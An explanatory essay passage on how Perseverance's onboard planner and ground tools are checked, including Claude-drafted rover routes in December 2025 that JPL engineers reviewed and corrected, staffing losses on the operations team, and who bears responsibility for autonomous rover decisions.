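On Mars, the planner has run between 5 and 55 times per sol, averaging about 16. Each new schedule replaces the last, so the final one cannot show why the planner moved an activity at noon. Reich and Chien explain that the rover sends Earth a summary of the whole schedule, including the state of each activity and the conditions at the beginning and end.

The summary leaves out most of the calculation. By January 2025, people had requested an average of about 30 activities per plan. If the planner considers 30 activities in each schedule, it would make 480 placements on a sol with 16 schedules and 1,650 on a sol with 55. The rover could record the times it considered for each activity and the energy forecast at every step, but sending all of this would use radio capacity that scientists need for pictures and measurements.

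Engineers recover the missing detail on Earth with a tool called test_gen, which reruns the planner's code from the starting conditions recorded on Mars. It shows every scheduling step and rebuilds the forecasts of energy, peak power and equipment use, so the rover needs to send only the inputs and the result.

Suppose a summary shows that the planner dropped a laser measurement when the battery was at 52 per cent. The engineers rerun the code and find that the measurement would have taken the charge down to 39 per cent, just below the 40 per cent minimum. They could then repeat the calculation with a starting charge of 54 per cent. If the measurement now fits, they know that the shortage of energy was the only obstacle. (These numbers are invented.)

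This method works only if the computer on Earth has the same software and inputs as the rover. Remote Agent's team unknowingly used different files of asteroid goals on the spacecraft and on the ground.

An exact rerun can also repeat a mistake. If the rover overestimates its battery charge, engineers who start from the recorded charge will get the same schedule, and it will seem reasonable. They need other evidence, such as the battery's voltage, to find the error. Rerunning the scheduling code also wouldn't reveal a fault like Remote Agent's deadlock, which depended on the timing of separate threads.

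Most of the team needs a simpler account of the sol. Under the old system, the plan they sent was usually an adequate record of what the rover did. Now a program called AutoRML copies the plan and replaces the planned times with those in the latest telemetry. The rover may send this telemetry before finishing the plan, so the telemetry includes the planner's latest schedule for the remaining activities. Engineers use the updated copy to estimate power use and set up the next simulation.

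Castano and colleagues (2023) describe Caspian, a viewer for rover drives. It shows the paths that the rover's software calculated, its height map and the places it classified as dangerous. Engineers can use it to tell whether a strange detour came from a real obstacle or an error in the map.

Good explanations matter most when something goes wrong. Hazelrig and colleagues write that unfamiliar failures can shake the confidence of experienced operators, because their causes are harder to find than simple command errors. Operators cannot see some of the planner's workarounds for heating, so the rover can seem to violate the laws of physics.

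### Two routes drafted by an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had drafted on Earth as a series of waypoints. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

Claude worked from high-resolution Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter images and slope maps. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, then laid out a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers also gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised it, and wrote the commands in the language that rover drivers use.

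| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Collecting the maps and driving experience | JPL's engineers |
| Drafting the waypoints and commands | Claude |
| Predicting the result of the commands | JPL's simulated rover |
| Reviewing and changing the route | JPL's engineers |
| Finding a path between waypoints | Perseverance's own navigation software |

Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through the simulated rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They wanted to confirm that the commands suited the flight software and to predict the rover's position and any hazards on the way. According to Anthropic, the mission uses the same simulation every day. The number of variables shows how detailed the simulation is, but it is little evidence of how closely the simulated ground matches Mars. At Summerland Trail, for example, the soil looked familiar but gave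 the wheels much less grip than the team expected.

The engineers made only minor changes to the routes. In one place, ground-level pictures gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so they divided the route more finely there.

This change is hard to reconcile with JPL's announcement, which says that the AI created a safe route "without the input of human route planners". This may describe Claude's first draft, but people changed the route before the rover received it. JPL also says that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, whereas Anthropic says that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) says that the AI model both planned and executed the route, but the rover's own software chose the path between waypoints, as it does on an ordinary self-driven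 route.

### What two drives can show

The drives showed that an AI model could draft a route from orbital data and write it in the rover's command language, with little need for correction. The route doesn't seem to have slowed the rover. The second drive averaged 98 metres an hour over two and a half hours, close to Perseverance's usual self-driving speed.

Two successes say very little about reliability. If three in every ten AI-drafted routes failed, two in a row would still succeed about half the time:

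$$0.7^2 = 0.49$$

The drives were also a weak test of the waypoints, because engineers had corrected the route and the rover could steer around rocks that the model had missed. A better test would have people and the model plan routes across the same ground without seeing each other's work. Rover drivers could then count the corrections each route needed, without knowing who or what had planned it. JPL could do this with maps from earlier drives, without using the rover's time.

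Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the method to halve the time needed to plan a route. Neither Anthropic nor JPL gives measured times, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a good result. The saving depends on how long people spend checking the route. For example, if drafting takes two hours and checking takes one, halving the drafting time cuts the total from three hours to two. But if people need an extra half hour to check a route they did not draw, the saving falls to 30 minutes.

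No report of an AI-planned drive after the December drives seems to have appeared. In August, Loupia (2026) wrote in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing the rover's routes. This suggests that the method had not become routine, though Loupia may have been referring to the December drives.

### Fewer people to do the checking

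All of these checks depend on people with the time and knowledge to do them. Perseverance's robotic operations team controls and maintains the rover's driving, arm and sampling systems, and has had as many as 60 engineers. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, or 53.2 per cent of the team, left between September 2024 and December 2025. Because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40 per cent of them.

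These figures imply that the team started with about 47 people, lost 25 and gained 10. That would leave 32, about a third fewer than before.

Seven of the 25 went to other companies, five lost their jobs in layoffs at JPL, and four left because JPL changed its remote work policy. Cuts to the mission's budget removed another four. Four more moved to other jobs at JPL and one went back to university. The team lost five people in leading positions and had filled all but one of those posts by the time Maimone and colleagues wrote their account.

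In January 2025, a wildfire near JPL also stopped the mission's operations for 12 days. When work resumed, 17.6 per cent of the robotic operations team still could not live at home, and they took months to return to their usual number of shifts. Their colleagues covered for them, which left less time for long-term work.

Maimone and colleagues nevertheless call the period very productive, and it included the rover's longest one-day drive. The shortage did more harm to the testing of new driving features, which was still unfinished months after the software reached Mars. A small team will usually give priority to the next plan, because the rover sits idle without one but can still drive if a test is postponed. The team seems to have had enough people for daily operations, but not for testing as well.

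Very few people also have some of the necessary knowledge. Hazelrig and colleagues write that nobody could replace the engineers who keep the mission's planning system working as a whole. By March 2025, the onboard planner no longer had dedicated developers or testers, although several of the former ones still worked on the mission. The rerun tool can show each step of a strange schedule, but someone still has to recognise which step is wrong. That will become harder if experienced staff leave, and NASA has asked the mission to prepare for more than another decade of work.

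Anthropic suggests that AI-drafted routes would let operators fit in more drives by reducing the time spent on planning and training. But less training could weaken their review of the routes. Rover drivers learn to judge Martian ground partly by planning routes across it, and the drivers who reworked the corridor between the sand ripples needed that skill. A mission could preserve it by having new drivers plan some routes themselves before they see the model's version.

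### A scientist or an instrument?

Two researchers who observed the people running Spirit and Opportunity came to the view that scientists on Earth explore Mars through the rovers. NASA, by contrast, described those rovers as robotic geologists, and JPL called Perseverance a "six-wheeled scientist" when it announced the AI-planned drives.

William Clancey, a computer scientist, argues in *Working on Mars* (2012) that the scientists are the explorers. Members of the Spirit and Opportunity team said they felt as if they were on Mars, doing fieldwork. They picked the rocks to study, discussed the results and decided where to go next.

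The sociologist Janet Vertesi describes the same mission in *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015). Team members used their own bodies to work out what a rover could see or reach, for example by moving an arm as if it were the robot's. They processed the same picture in several ways to bring out different features of the ground, and they discussed each plan until everyone could accept it.

Clancey and Vertesi could watch people raise questions, argue over alternatives and interpret results in meetings and while working on pictures. This is better evidence of who is doing the science than a feeling of being on Mars, which does not show who is doing it.

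Studies of Spirit and Opportunity, however, examined rovers that made far fewer choices than Perseverance does. Those two rovers drove themselves for only about 5 per cent of their distance, while Perseverance has chosen its own path for about 75 per cent. AEGIS picked half of the targets for SuperCam's laser on the way to Bright Angel, and PIXL can autonomously measure a point for longer. A human field assistant who did all this would deserve some credit for the results. Castano and colleagues (2023) also say that onboard autonomy transfers some command authority from the ground to the spacecraft.

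Perseverance makes these choices using criteria people give it. AEGIS aimed the laser at a rock containing silica from an ancient hot-water system, but scientists on Earth worked out what the measurement meant. Asked about replacing people with autonomy, one member of the team preparing the planner answered, "Have to have someone to put intent into the system." People, not the rover, decide what is worth knowing about Mars and revise theories when a measurement is surprising. The rover still fits Clancey and Vertesi's description better than JPL's, though this instrument now makes many small decisions before anyone can review them.

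Whether we call a rover an instrument or a scientist affects who should answer for its mistakes. If the rover is an instrument, the people who design, configure and use it are responsible for what it does, including actions they did not foresee. Calling it a scientist makes it easier to blame the rover for a bad decision, but that would not improve the limits, tests or procedures.

Thinking of the rover as an instrument can also lead to unfair blame if investigators look only at the person who sent the last command. A driver who approves a plan may have no way of knowing that a slip table is wrong or that an earlier test missed a fault. Mars Global Surveyor's operators followed their procedures, but the procedures were inadequate. Managers who set procedures, or who decide how many people will check a plan, share responsibility for the result.

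JPL's engineers reviewed and changed Claude's routes for the December drives before sending them to Mars, so the engineers were responsible for the decision to drive. Anthropic could share the blame if its model had a flaw that the engineers could not reasonably have found. JPL's managers would be responsible if the engineers had missed an obvious hazard because they lacked the time or training to check the route properly.
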